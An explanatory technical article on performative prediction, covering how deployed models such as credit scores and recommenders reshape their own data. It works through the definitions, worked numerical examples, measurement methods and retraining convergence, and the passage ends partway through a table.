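# Training models that stay accurate and fair when people respond to them

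## How a deployed model changes the data it is used on

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies predictions that change what they predict. A predictive model is a formula fitted to past records. A bank, for instance, fits a formula to earlier borrowers' incomes, debts and repayment histories, then uses it to estimate a new applicant's risk of default. The standard theory assumes that new cases will resemble the old ones. This is reasonable for handwriting or weather, but it often fails for people, because they and the institutions that deal with them act on the predictions.

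The bank trains a model on its records and deploys it, meaning it starts using the model for real decisions. Applicants and loan officers respond. Months or years later, the bank's records hold a different mix of files and outcomes, the bank fits its next model to those, and the cycle starts again. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, counts credit scores, election polls, traffic estimates and AI assistants among the predictions that run in such a loop. These predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. A platform gives a prominent place on the screen to a video it expects to be popular, and the video collects clicks as a result. When a navigation service reports that a road is quick, drivers fill it, which slows traffic.

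The mathematical framework comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Its forerunners, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, include earlier work on published forecasts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that publishing an economic forecast undermines it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still be accurate if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. In computer science, the most closely related work is on strategic classification, which studies people who adjust their data to get a better decision, and, from about 2018 on, on feedback loops and fairness.

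### How people and institutions respond

People can change their features, which are the information about them that the model reads. Suppose a company screens applicants for a software job with a model that gives credit for contributions to open-source projects, and applicants who learn this start contributing more. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) use this example in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* to distinguish gaming from improvement. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, the applicants have improved, and both the prediction and the true outcome go up. If skilled engineers merely tend to write such code, the extra contributions raise the applicants' scores but not their skill, which is gaming. The company sees the same increase in contributions either way, so it has to know what causes skill to tell the two apart. Miller and colleagues prove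 that designing a rule that encourages improvement is as hard as working out that causal structure.

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran twelve studies with 13,342 people and found that those who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical than those who expected a human. In one study, 513 participants imagined applying to a college. On a seven-point scale of analytical approach, they averaged 6.00 under AI assessment and 5.59 under human assessment. A field test with 278 applications on the freelancing platform Upwork found a difference in the same direction (4.41 against 4.02), although the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. These studies compared reactions to AI and human assessors. They don't show how behavior would differ between one model and another, which someone choosing a model needs to know.

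A population can also change because people join or leave, even if no individual changes. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of voice assistants, which recognize native speakers better than non-native ones. Frustrated non-native speakers may stop using the product. The company's new recordings then come mostly from native speakers, and a model trained on them may serve the remaining non-native speakers even worse.

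Finally, the decision that follows a prediction can change the outcome. A bank that rates an applicant as risky may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely, even though the data in the application are unchanged. Sometimes changing the outcome is the goal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes school districts in the United States that estimate each student's chance of graduating so that they can help those with low chances. If the help works, the low predictions turn out wrong, as the districts intended.

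A model can also do harm while its predictions still look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital fits a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and treats only patients with good predicted survival, who are the ones with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who would have gained from it. Those patients now die sooner, which widens the difference in survival between the two groups, and the model separates them even better than before. A hospital that monitored only how well the model separates the groups would conclude that the deployment had gone well.

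Besides changing behavior and outcomes, a decision can prevent outcomes from being observed. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adds this problem to the standard framework.

### Shifts with outside causes

Data change for many reasons unrelated to a model. Statisticians often call any such change over time drift. A performative shift is the part that deploying the model causes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two causes of change in a hospital's data. An aging population changes the mix of patients whatever software the hospital runs, while a model that sorts incoming patients by urgency may itself change who arrives and when.

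The distinction matters because the owner of a model can influence only the performative shift. Aging would have happened under any model, so the hospital can only keep up with it. With a performative shift, choosing a model also means choosing future data. Two credit models may do equally well on today's records but lead to quite different applicants next year, and comparing them on today's records won't show which is better to deploy. An outside trend can also go on indefinitely, and the model has to be retrained to keep up. When the shift comes from earlier deployments, retraining may, under some conditions, produce a model that no longer needs changing.

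### The definitions

Write $z$ for one record, usually a person's features together with the outcome, and $\theta$ (theta) for the parameters of a model, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on the record $z$; the squared difference between prediction and outcome is a common choice. A distribution $P$ describes how often each possible record turns up. The risk of the model on $P$ is its average loss there:

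$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, P) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}$ means the average over records drawn from $P$. Ordinary training looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest risk and treats $P$ as fixed.

Perdomo and colleagues drop the fixed $P$ and put a distribution map in its place. This is a rule $D$ that gives, for each model $\theta$ that someone could deploy, the distribution $D(\theta)$ of the records that would follow. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

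$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)).$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice because the model makes the predictions and its deployment also shapes the records. It is often useful to separate these roles by writing $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))$ for the average loss of model $\theta$ on the data that results from deploying another model $\varphi$ (phi). A bank in effect estimates this quantity whenever it tests a candidate model on records gathered under its current one.

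The map relies on some strong simplifications. It has no memory, so the same model always leads to the same data, whatever the bank deployed before. It also describes the data after people have finished responding. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a change in a navigation system, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a new credit model works. Some researchers therefore use an extended version in which the next distribution depends on the present one as well as on the model. The map also depends on the model's exact parameters, which applicants rarely know. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. In experiments, researchers either invent the whole map or use a semi-synthetic approach, adding an invented response to real records.

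Outside causes fit into the same notation. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at round $t$ as a mixture,

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t,$$

in which $P_t$ is a distribution that the model does not affect and $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, is its share of the data. At $\alpha_t = 0$ the shift is purely performative and at $\alpha_t = 1$ it is ordinary drift. They argue that most real cases lie in between. A bank that introduces a new model at the start of a recession and then sees more defaults is looking at both at once.

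Given a distribution map, one can ask for two different things. A stable point is a model that is already the best fit to the data it produces:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})),$$

where $\arg\min$ means the value of $\theta$ at which the expression is smallest. The data here stay fixed at $D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})$ while $\theta$ varies. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk, and for it the data vary along with the model:

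$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)).$$

It is easy to check whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting new data, fitting a second model to them, and seeing whether the first still does as well as the second. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces always seem to confirm it, even when a better model exists. It is much harder to tell whether a model is optimal, because that depends on the data that every other model would have produced.

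How hard any of this is depends on how strongly the data react. The map has sensitivity $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) if, for every pair of models $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert.$$

The term $\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$ on the right is the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. The term $W_1$ on the left is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, $W_1$ is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the data distribution does not depend on the model, so the stable point and the optimum are both the ordinary best fit.

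### An example with numbers

A case small enough to solve by hand shows how the two come apart. Let $z$ and $\theta$ be single numbers and let the loss be

$$\ell(z;\theta) = -z\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2,$$

where $z$ has mean $1 + a\theta$ and variance 1. One can think of $\theta$ as how heavily a platform promotes a series of videos, of $z$ as the viewing time that each unit of promotion brings in, and of $\theta^2/2$ as the cost of promoting. A negative loss is then a gain. The number $a$ is the strength of the response: when it is positive, promotion builds an audience that makes further promotion more rewarding. Deployment slides the whole distribution of $z$ along the line without changing its shape, a pattern that Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, list under the name location family. Sliding a heap by some distance takes exactly that much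 work per unit of earth, so the sensitivity here is the size of $a$.

Because $z$ enters the loss only through $-z\theta$, the average loss depends only on the mean of $z$. For a model $\theta$ on data from model $\varphi$,

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi)) = -(1 + a\varphi)\,\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2.$$

With the data held fixed, the derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $-(1 + a\varphi) + \theta$, which is zero at $\theta = 1 + a\varphi$. The best fit always equals the mean of the current data.

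Now set $a = 0.25$. A platform that has not yet promoted the series sees a mean of 1, chooses $\theta = 1$ and expects a risk of $-0.5$. The audience grows, the mean rises to 1.25 and the actual risk is $-0.75$, but $\theta = 1$ has ceased to be the best fit. A stable point has to satisfy $\theta = 1 + a\theta$, so

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \frac{1}{1-a} = \frac{4}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}\!\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right) = -\tfrac{16}{9} + \tfrac{8}{9} \approx -0.889.$$

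For the optimum, the model's own response goes into the formula before the derivative does. The performative risk is $-(1 + a\theta)\theta + \theta^2/2 = -\theta + (\tfrac{1}{2} - a)\theta^2$. Its derivative, $-1 + (1 - 2a)\theta$, is zero at

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \frac{1}{1-2a} = 2, \qquad \mathrm{PR}(2) = -2 + 1 = -1.$$

| Deployed model $\theta$ | Mean of $z$ afterwards, which is also the best fit | Performative risk |
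|---|---|---|
| 1 (fitted before any response) | 1.25 | −0.750 |
| 4/3 (stable point) | 4/3 | −0.889 |
| 2 (performative optimum) | 1.5 | −1.000 |

Retraining stops at $\theta = 4/3$, short of the better model, because it takes the latest data as given. A slightly higher $\theta$ would make almost no difference to the loss on the current data, since $4/3$ is already the best fit to them. It would also enlarge the audience, which would lower the loss, but retraining ignores this effect. The optimum, $\theta = 2$, takes the effect into account and is therefore a poor fit to its own data. A platform at $\theta = 2$ that refitted in the usual way would move down to 1.5, expecting a risk of $-1.125$. Once the audience had shrunk in response, the risk would be about $-0.94$, which is worse than the $-1$ it started with.

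Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to achieve low risk. Learning fits the data as they are, and steering moves the data to where they are easier to fit or more profitable. When the platform goes from 4/3 to 2, it loses 0.222 on the old data and gains 0.333 from the shift.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how steering can be more troubling than it seems in video promotion. A feature $x$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the model predicts that an event will happen with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta x$, and the true probability is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, so the prediction pushes the outcome in its own direction. Here $\mu$ (mu) measures how informative the feature would be without any model. Under squared error, the stable point is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, the same expressions as above with $\mu$ in place of 1. Suppose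 $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. For people with $x = +1$, the stable model predicts about 77 percent, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 90 percent when the true probability is 80 percent. Despite this overconfidence, it has the lower average squared error, 0.170 against 0.179, because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes more lopsided and so easier to predict. If the event is default on a loan, the bank has improved its score by pushing more of its high-risk customers into default. Low performative risk means that the average loss is low after the model is deployed, and whether that is good for anyone depends on what the loss function measures.

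### Worst cases and groups

So far the distribution map has been known exactly. In practice a bank has a sample of past records and perhaps a guess about the response, and either may be wrong. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a general method for training under this kind of doubt. It looks for the model with the lowest worst-case loss over a whole set of distributions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q:\ d(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, Q).$$

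$P$ is the observed or assumed distribution, $Q$ is any alternative to it, $d$ measures how far apart the two are, and the radius $\rho$ (rho) is the largest departure the model should withstand. For $d$, Xue and Sun use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over records drawn from $Q$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each record's likelihood under $Q$ to its likelihood under $P$.

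The video example illustrates the effect of the radius. With the response switched off ($a = 0$) and $z$ normally distributed with mean 1, a radius of 0.02 allows means as low as 0.8, and the robust choice is $\theta = 0.8$, whereas ordinary training would choose 1. If the mean really is 1, the robust model has a slightly higher risk, $-0.48$ instead of $-0.50$. If the mean is 0.8, its risk is lower than the ordinary model's by 0.02. A larger radius protects against larger shifts but increases the risk further when the mean stays at 1, so the choice of $\rho$ matters a good deal.

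An average can also conceal who bears the loss. Suppose the population consists of groups, with $p_s$ the share of group $s$ and $D_s$ the distribution of its records, so that the whole is the mixture $\sum_s p_s D_s$. For two groups A and B, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, measure unfairness by the group loss gap,

$$\Delta(\theta) = \left|\,\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D_A) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D_B)\,\right|,$$

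the difference in average loss between the groups. One of their examples has a group A with 70 percent of the population, whose records all equal 1, and a group B with 30 percent, whose records all equal 0. The loss is the squared error $(\theta - z)^2$. The lowest average loss is at $\theta = 0.7$, where members of A suffer a loss of 0.09 and members of B one of 0.49, a gap of 0.40. Choosing $\theta = 0.5$ closes the gap and raises the average loss from 0.21 to 0.25.

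A response can change the gap in two ways. It can change the records within a group, as when members of one group can afford to make their files look better and members of the other cannot. It can also change each group's share of the population, which does not affect the current model's gap but does affect the next model's. If group B shrank to 20 percent of the population, the best average fit would move to 0.8 and the gap would widen to 0.60.

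## Measuring how the environment responds

The platform in the video example knew that the response strength was $a = 0.25$. A real platform has to estimate this number from records that also change for other reasons, and find out which route the response takes.

Three comparisons help show how a model is changing the data. Each group's share of the records changes when people join or leave. Features change within a group when people adjust their files. Outcomes change among people with the same features when the decision alters what happens to them, which researchers call outcome performativity. In its pure form, as Kehrenberg and colleagues define it, the features stay the same and the model affects each person only through that person's own prediction. These causes can be mistaken for one another. If the poorest applicants stop applying to a bank, the average income in its files rises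 although nobody earns more. If applicants inflate a feature, repayment falls among people with the same recorded value, as if the bank's decisions had caused the defaults. Following the same people over time helps distinguish these cases.

### Before and after a release

The cheapest measurement compares the data before and after a release. Suppose the platform first runs model $\theta = 0$, which gives the series no promotion, and sees a mean of 1. It then releases $\theta = 1$ and sees a mean of 1.25. The estimated response is

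$$\hat a = \frac{1.25 - 1}{1 - 0} = 0.25,$$

which is correct. Now suppose that winter began between the two releases and would have raised viewing time by 0.1 under any model. The second mean is 1.35 and the estimate is 0.35. In general the estimate equals $a$ plus the drift divided by the change in $\theta$, so a larger sample only makes the wrong answer more precise. A drift of $-0.25$ would have hidden the response altogether.

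If the platform acts on the mistaken estimate $a = 0.35$, it will choose $1/(1-0.7) \approx 3.3$ as the optimum and expect a risk of about $-1.67$. If the winter rise lasts, the actual risk there is $-0.89$, which is worse than the $-1.21$ it would get at the true optimum, now 2.2. Waiting longer before the second measurement gives viewers time to respond, but it also allows more drift.

### Two models at the same time

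Running both models at once on randomly chosen groups removes this bias, because winter affects both groups. The means are then 1.1 and 1.35, and the difference is 0.25 again. The estimate still has sampling noise, which makes small model updates poor experiments. With $n$ viewers in each group and a variance of 1, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{2/n}\,/\,|\theta_1 - \theta_0|$. For 1,000 viewers per group, this is 0.045 if the models differ by 1. If they differ by only 0.1, it is 0.45, and the platform cannot tell a response of 0.25 from none.

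*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10 percent of users, it added a small constant to these reminders' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the first group received a reminder, against 2 percent of the second. Late-night use went up by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

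Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. In their account, the reminders produced new evidence of what these users liked, so the recommender showed them more of it. To check the design, they confirmed that among people who never used the app at night, both groups were about equally likely to have seen a reminder. The size of the effect is still surprising. Only about 16 in every 100 treated users saw a reminder because of the campaign. If the whole increase came from them, each increased their viewing by roughly 90 percent of an average user's late-night viewing after seeing at most one boosted video.

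The experiment shows that a small change to a ranking rule can change behavior on a live platform. It does not give a value for $a$, because the platform kept the size of the boost secret. It also measures the users' reaction together with the recommender's later learning from that reaction. Part of the effect lasted after the campaign ended, so a team that stopped measuring then would have missed it.

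Comparing random groups gives the right answer only if treating one group doesn't affect the other. Suppose viewers who see the promoted series recommend it to friends in the unpromoted group, whose mean rises from 1.1 to 1.2. The measured difference then falls to 0.15. The comparison can also overstate an effect. Job seekers who receive training may take jobs that untrained ones would have had, which makes training look more effective than it would be if everyone received it. Assigning whole cities to one model or the other reduces these effects between groups, but leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

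Outsiders can sometimes measure a platform's influence without its cooperation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomized experiment from 2024 that used a browser extension to estimate how the position of search results affects clicks. *Performative Power* (2022) defines the quantity to estimate as the average effect of swapping the first two items on whether a viewer consumes the item originally in the first slot. Researchers have also estimated position effects without experiments, for instance by comparing items that narrowly won a better slot with items that narrowly missed it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that the position effect is a lower bound on performative power, a measure of how far a firm can change its users' behavior through its algorithm. The bound requires that one user's clicks do not influence another's, and that the firm can change scores enough to swap neighboring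 items.

### A group the model never touches

A hold-out group is a part of the population that the model does not affect, such as patients who receive standard care whatever their predicted risk. If the group is chosen at random, comparing it with everyone else measures the effect of using the model at all. Tracking the group over time also reveals outside drift, such as the winter rise from 1 to 1.1 in the video example. A hold-out group cannot show which of two candidate models is better.

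The held-out group is also hard to keep free of influence. Applicants who know that a bank uses a model, but not whether it will be used on them, may adjust their files anyway. Someone also has to decide on the held-out applications. If loan officers do, the interest rates they set affect defaults too, so the baseline includes the officers' influence. Fybish and Susnjak add an ethical objection, which is strongest in medicine, where held-out patients forgo any benefit from the model.

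### Random predictions

A more direct test for outcome performativity can be run before a model exists. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin flip, let the usual decision follow, record the outcome, and use a chi-squared test to check whether outcomes differ between the two groups. The coin flip is essential because a working model sorts people by their features, so its "will default" and "will repay" groups would have different default rates even if the predictions influenced nobody.

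Gower-Winter and Krempl also work out how many cases the test needs. If the outcome occurs with probability $\alpha_0$ after a prediction of 0 and $\alpha_1$ after a prediction of 1, the number per group is

$$N = 3.841 \cdot \frac{2\,\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2},$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two probabilities and 3.841 is the chi-squared threshold at the 5 percent level. Suppose that predicting default raises the default rate from 20 to 25 percent, through a higher interest rate. The formula gives about 540 applicants per group. For a rise from 20 to 21 percent it gives about 12,500. These figures are on the low side, because at this $N$ the expected result only just reaches the threshold and the test misses a real effect about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detection takes roughly twice as many.

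Gower-Winter and Krempl call settings with fewer than $N$ available cases "regions of indistinguishability." Their main tests use real datasets with an invented response, but they also reuse data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, center or right of the page. They treat the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome, and find an effect in the men's section ($p = 0.014$) but none in the women's ($p = 0.87$). The men's effect is so small that the test found it in only 52 percent of random samples of 100,000.

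The test compares averages, so it can miss a response that raises the outcome for some people and lowers it for others. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one. The test can also take years, because a borrower may not default on a five-year loan until the fifth year. In lending or medicine, randomizing predictions means assigning interest rates or treatments at random, which may be unacceptable. The test also captures little of how applicants respond when they study a lender's general rules and change their files before applying, because randomizing individual predictions does not vary those rules.

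### Self-caused drift in a stream of data

Owners of systems that receive records continuously, such as fraud filters, may want to know whether their system's predictions are causing the changes they see in those records. Standard drift detectors do not distinguish between causes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called CheckerBoard, which divides the range of one feature into bands and forces the predictions to alternate between 1 and 0 from band to band. After a fixed number of records, called the trial length, the bands swap predictions. If predictions attract or repel particular records, the mix of records should change in step with the swaps. A trend with an outside cause would not be expected to follow them.

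In simulations with 100,000 records each, longer trials and stronger responses made detection easier. On water-quality and loan data with artificial responses added, CheckerBoard nearly always detected all but the weakest response. It detected no response in credit-card data in which only 0.17 percent of cases were fraudulent. Between 0 and 20 percent of runs without any response raised a false alarm, a high rate for a test set at the 1 percent level. Outside drift can also make the method unreliable if sudden changes happen more often than the swaps, or if a cluster of records moves from one band into the next during a trial.

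CheckerBoard has to misclassify some cases on purpose. A detector that tracks the deployed model's error rate avoids this, but in the same experiments it missed the response every time because the feedback did not raise the model's error. CheckerBoard worked less well when a real classifier handled part of the stream and the data stabilized in response to it. Once the data have stabilized, there is no drift left to detect, although another model would still change them. The absence of drift is therefore weak evidence that people do not respond.

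### What past deployments can reveal

Real models have many parameters, and the response to each may differ. Take the location model that Xue and Sun use as an example,

$$z = z_0 + A\theta,$$

where $z_0$ is a record as it would be under $\theta = 0$ and the matrix $A$ describes the response. Suppose a company has deployed $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ and observed the means $\mu_0, \mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$. Subtracting the first mean from each of the others removes the unknown mean of $z_0$ and leaves $K$ equations:

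$$\mu_k - \mu_0 = A(\theta_k - \theta_0), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Let $v$ be a direction at right angles to every difference $\theta_k - \theta_0$, and let $u$ be any nonzero vector. The matrix $A' = A + uv^{\top}$ satisfies the same equations as $A$, because $v^{\top}(\theta_k - \theta_0) = 0$, but it predicts a different response to a move along $v$. The data therefore determine $A$ only along the directions the company has tried and their combinations. If the model has $d$ parameters, determining all of $A$ takes at least $d + 1$ deployments.

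Suppose the platform can promote its series on the home page and by email, with strengths $\theta = (\theta_1, \theta_2)$. It deploys $(0,0)$ and then $(1,1)$, and the mean rises from 1 to 1.25. The responses to the home page and the emails add up to 0.25, but they could be 0.25 and 0, or 0 and 0.25, or even 1 and $-0.75$ if the emails annoy people. Deploying $(1,0)$ next would separate the two responses, while deploying $(2,2)$ would only check whether the combined response is linear.

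For any two deployments, the distance between the two data distributions divided by the distance between the two models is a lower limit on the sensitivity $\varepsilon$. The standard guarantees for retraining need an upper limit, which these two deployments cannot give because an untried model may shift the data more for the same change in the model.

A company that has retrained its model for years already has a series of deployments, and Hardt proves that under ideal conditions a few consecutive ones are enough to measure the response. Suppose the average outcome for each kind of case is a fixed part plus a constant multiple $\beta$ of the deployed prediction, and the company fits each new model by least squares to unlimited data. Each change in the model is then $\beta$ times the previous change, so the company can calculate $\beta$ from three successive models. In the video example,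 retraining from 0 produces 1 and then 1.25, so the changes are 1 and 0.25, and $\beta = 0.25/1 = 0.25$.

Hardt also shows that this fails when the fixed part or the response changes over time, unless one knows something about how they change. If the winter rise of 0.1 occurs in the second round, the models are 0, 1, 1.35 and the ratio is 0.35. If it occurs a round later, the models are 0, 1, 1.25, 1.4125, and the ratio of the last two changes is $0.1625/0.25 = 0.65$. The changes between models shrink as retraining settles, so the same drift distorts the ratio more.

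When a model has many parameters, the history must contain changes in enough independent directions. Retraining does not ensure this, because each change is the response matrix applied to the previous change. If the first change lies along a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, all later changes do too, and the history can't be used to estimate the response in other directions. A company that wants to measure how people respond to its models has to vary them deliberately.

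*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) provides the theory for confidence intervals when the distribution map has a chosen formula with unknown parameters to estimate. The method combines labeled records with machine predictions in place of missing labels, and under the paper's conditions no comparable estimator is more precise in large samples. These intervals account for sampling noise. In the before-and-after comparison, the interval would have narrowed around 0.35.

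### From existing users to everyone

Companies usually try a model on some users first. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study what such a trial can show about the whole population when both groups react to the model's predictions. Their example is a navigation company that tests a model in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave as predicted while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. Retraining on the test drivers' data then makes the model look better and better as it becomes less suited to the population. Scale alone could cause this reversal, because a few hundred drivers can switch to a quiet road and still get the quick trip the model predicted, but a hundred thousand would fill the road.

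Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse a model can perform in the population than in the sample. The limits depend on the share of sampled people whose data change after deployment. In a random sample, this share estimates how many people in the population will react, and pooling several rounds makes the estimate more precise. The share does not show the direction of their reactions, so the limits have to allow for the worst direction.

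They illustrate this with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3 percent, had at least one changed feature 14 days later. With 95 percent confidence, the loss of a model retrained on these data would be at most 0.3 higher in the population than in the sample. Nearly all of that bound (0.29) comes from the 3 percent whose data changed. A model that gives everyone a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69, so the bound is loose, though the true gap may be much smaller. The exercise does not measure a response to predictions, because the records contain no predictions and the 1,816 include people whose data changed for any reason.

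In a second exercise, with 41,585 people, Rodemann and colleagues simulated a job center that trains the 1 to 50 percent of clients with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment. They assumed that training always leads to a job. The limit rose as the center trained a larger share of clients. They conclude that there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it, in that the more clients the center helps, the less it can guarantee about its predictions for new ones.

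### How much effort a case deserves

Few organizations can do all of this for every model. Fybish and Susnjak suggest sorting cases by strength and impact, each rated low, medium or high. Strength is how far deployment changes the data, and impact is how serious the consequences of that change are, for better or worse. Impact does not include the general importance of the prediction. A hurricane forecast may save many lives, but its impact is rated low because it does not alter the storm. They give one example for each combination of ratings.

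| Strength | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Earthquake aftershocks | Retail stock planning | One-time exploitation of a market flaw |
| Medium | Personal music recommendations | Online shop recommendations | Bail decisions |
| High | Computer-game characters | Surge pricing | Credit scoring |

When strength is low and impact is low or medium, they recommend ordinary monitoring for outside drift. When strength is medium or high but impact is low, they consider automatic retraining or optimization safe enough. When impact is high, they recommend human governance and redesign, regardless of strength. For shop recommendations and surge pricing, which have medium impact, they propose algorithmic methods.

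Fybish and Susnjak call the ratings subjective, and some of them are debatable. They rate the market exploit as low in strength because the model is used only once, yet they also say the exploit permanently changes how the market works. They give bail decisions a medium rating because a judge stands between the score and the outcome, but one would have to measure how much judges defer to the score. The matrix is most useful as a first guess about where to spend money on experiments. A shop could start by showing two rankings to random groups of customers. A bank has less freedom to assign interest rates at random, even though credit scoring has the highest rating on both scales.

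## Retraining on the newest data

An organization can retrain its models without ever measuring how people respond to them. Repeated risk minimization is the idealized form of this practice. A bank deploys model $\theta_t$, waits until applicants have responded, collects the new records and fits its next model to those records alone:

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t), \qquad G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_t)).$$

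It then deploys $\theta_{t+1}$ and starts again. The function $G$ maps a deployed model to the model that best fits the data resulting from that deployment. A stable point is a model with $G(\theta) = \theta$. Whether retraining reaches one depends on the loss function and on how strongly people respond.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which retraining always leads to a stable point. The loss must be strongly convex with a constant $\gamma$, meaning that at a distance $r$ from the best fit its slope is at least $\gamma r$. It must also be smooth with a constant $\beta$, meaning that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit change in the parameters or in the record. If the population's sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is below $\gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining approaches it from any starting model.

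The proof compares two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. On the data from $\theta'$, the average loss has slope zero at $G(\theta')$, because it is lowest there. On the data from $\theta$, the slope at that same point may differ from zero, but only because the records differ. The records differ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ in earth mover's distance, so by smoothness the slope is at most $\beta\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$. By strong convexity it is also at least $\gamma$ times the distance from $G(\theta')$ to the best fit $G(\theta)$. Putting the two limits together gives

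$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most that factor. Retraining is then a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating it leads to a single stable point. Ten rounds are enough to cut the distance to that point a thousandfold if the factor is 0.5, and 66 rounds are enough if it is 0.9.

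Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold. Strong convexity matters even when people barely respond. Suppose promotion costs nothing, so the loss is $-z\theta$. Suppose also that $\theta$ must lie between $-1$ and 1, and that the mean of $z$ is $-0.01\theta$. Deploying $\theta = 1$ makes the mean slightly negative, so the best fit is $-1$. Deploying $-1$ makes the mean slightly positive, so the best fit is 1 again, and retraining alternates between 1 and $-1$ forever. Adding a promotion cost of $k\theta^2/2$ to the loss makes retraining converge for any $k$ above 0.01.

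The theorem assumes unlimited data in every round. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, with limited samples, retraining gets close to the stable point and stays there, provided that $\varepsilon$ is below half the earlier limit. The sample size their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of features. In their semi-synthetic test on a public credit dataset, simulated applicants changed features such as their number of open credit lines to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the response was weak and diverged when it was strong.

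### Settling, running away and swinging

In the video example, the slope of the loss is $\theta - z$, so $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1. Retraining therefore converges whenever the response $a$ is between $-1$ and 1. The best fit is $G(\theta) = 1 + a\theta$, so each change in the model is exactly $a$ times the previous one.

| Response $a$ | Models, starting from $\theta = 0$ | Stable point | Changes between models |
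|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0, 1, 1.25, 1.3125 | 4/3 | Same direction, shrinking |
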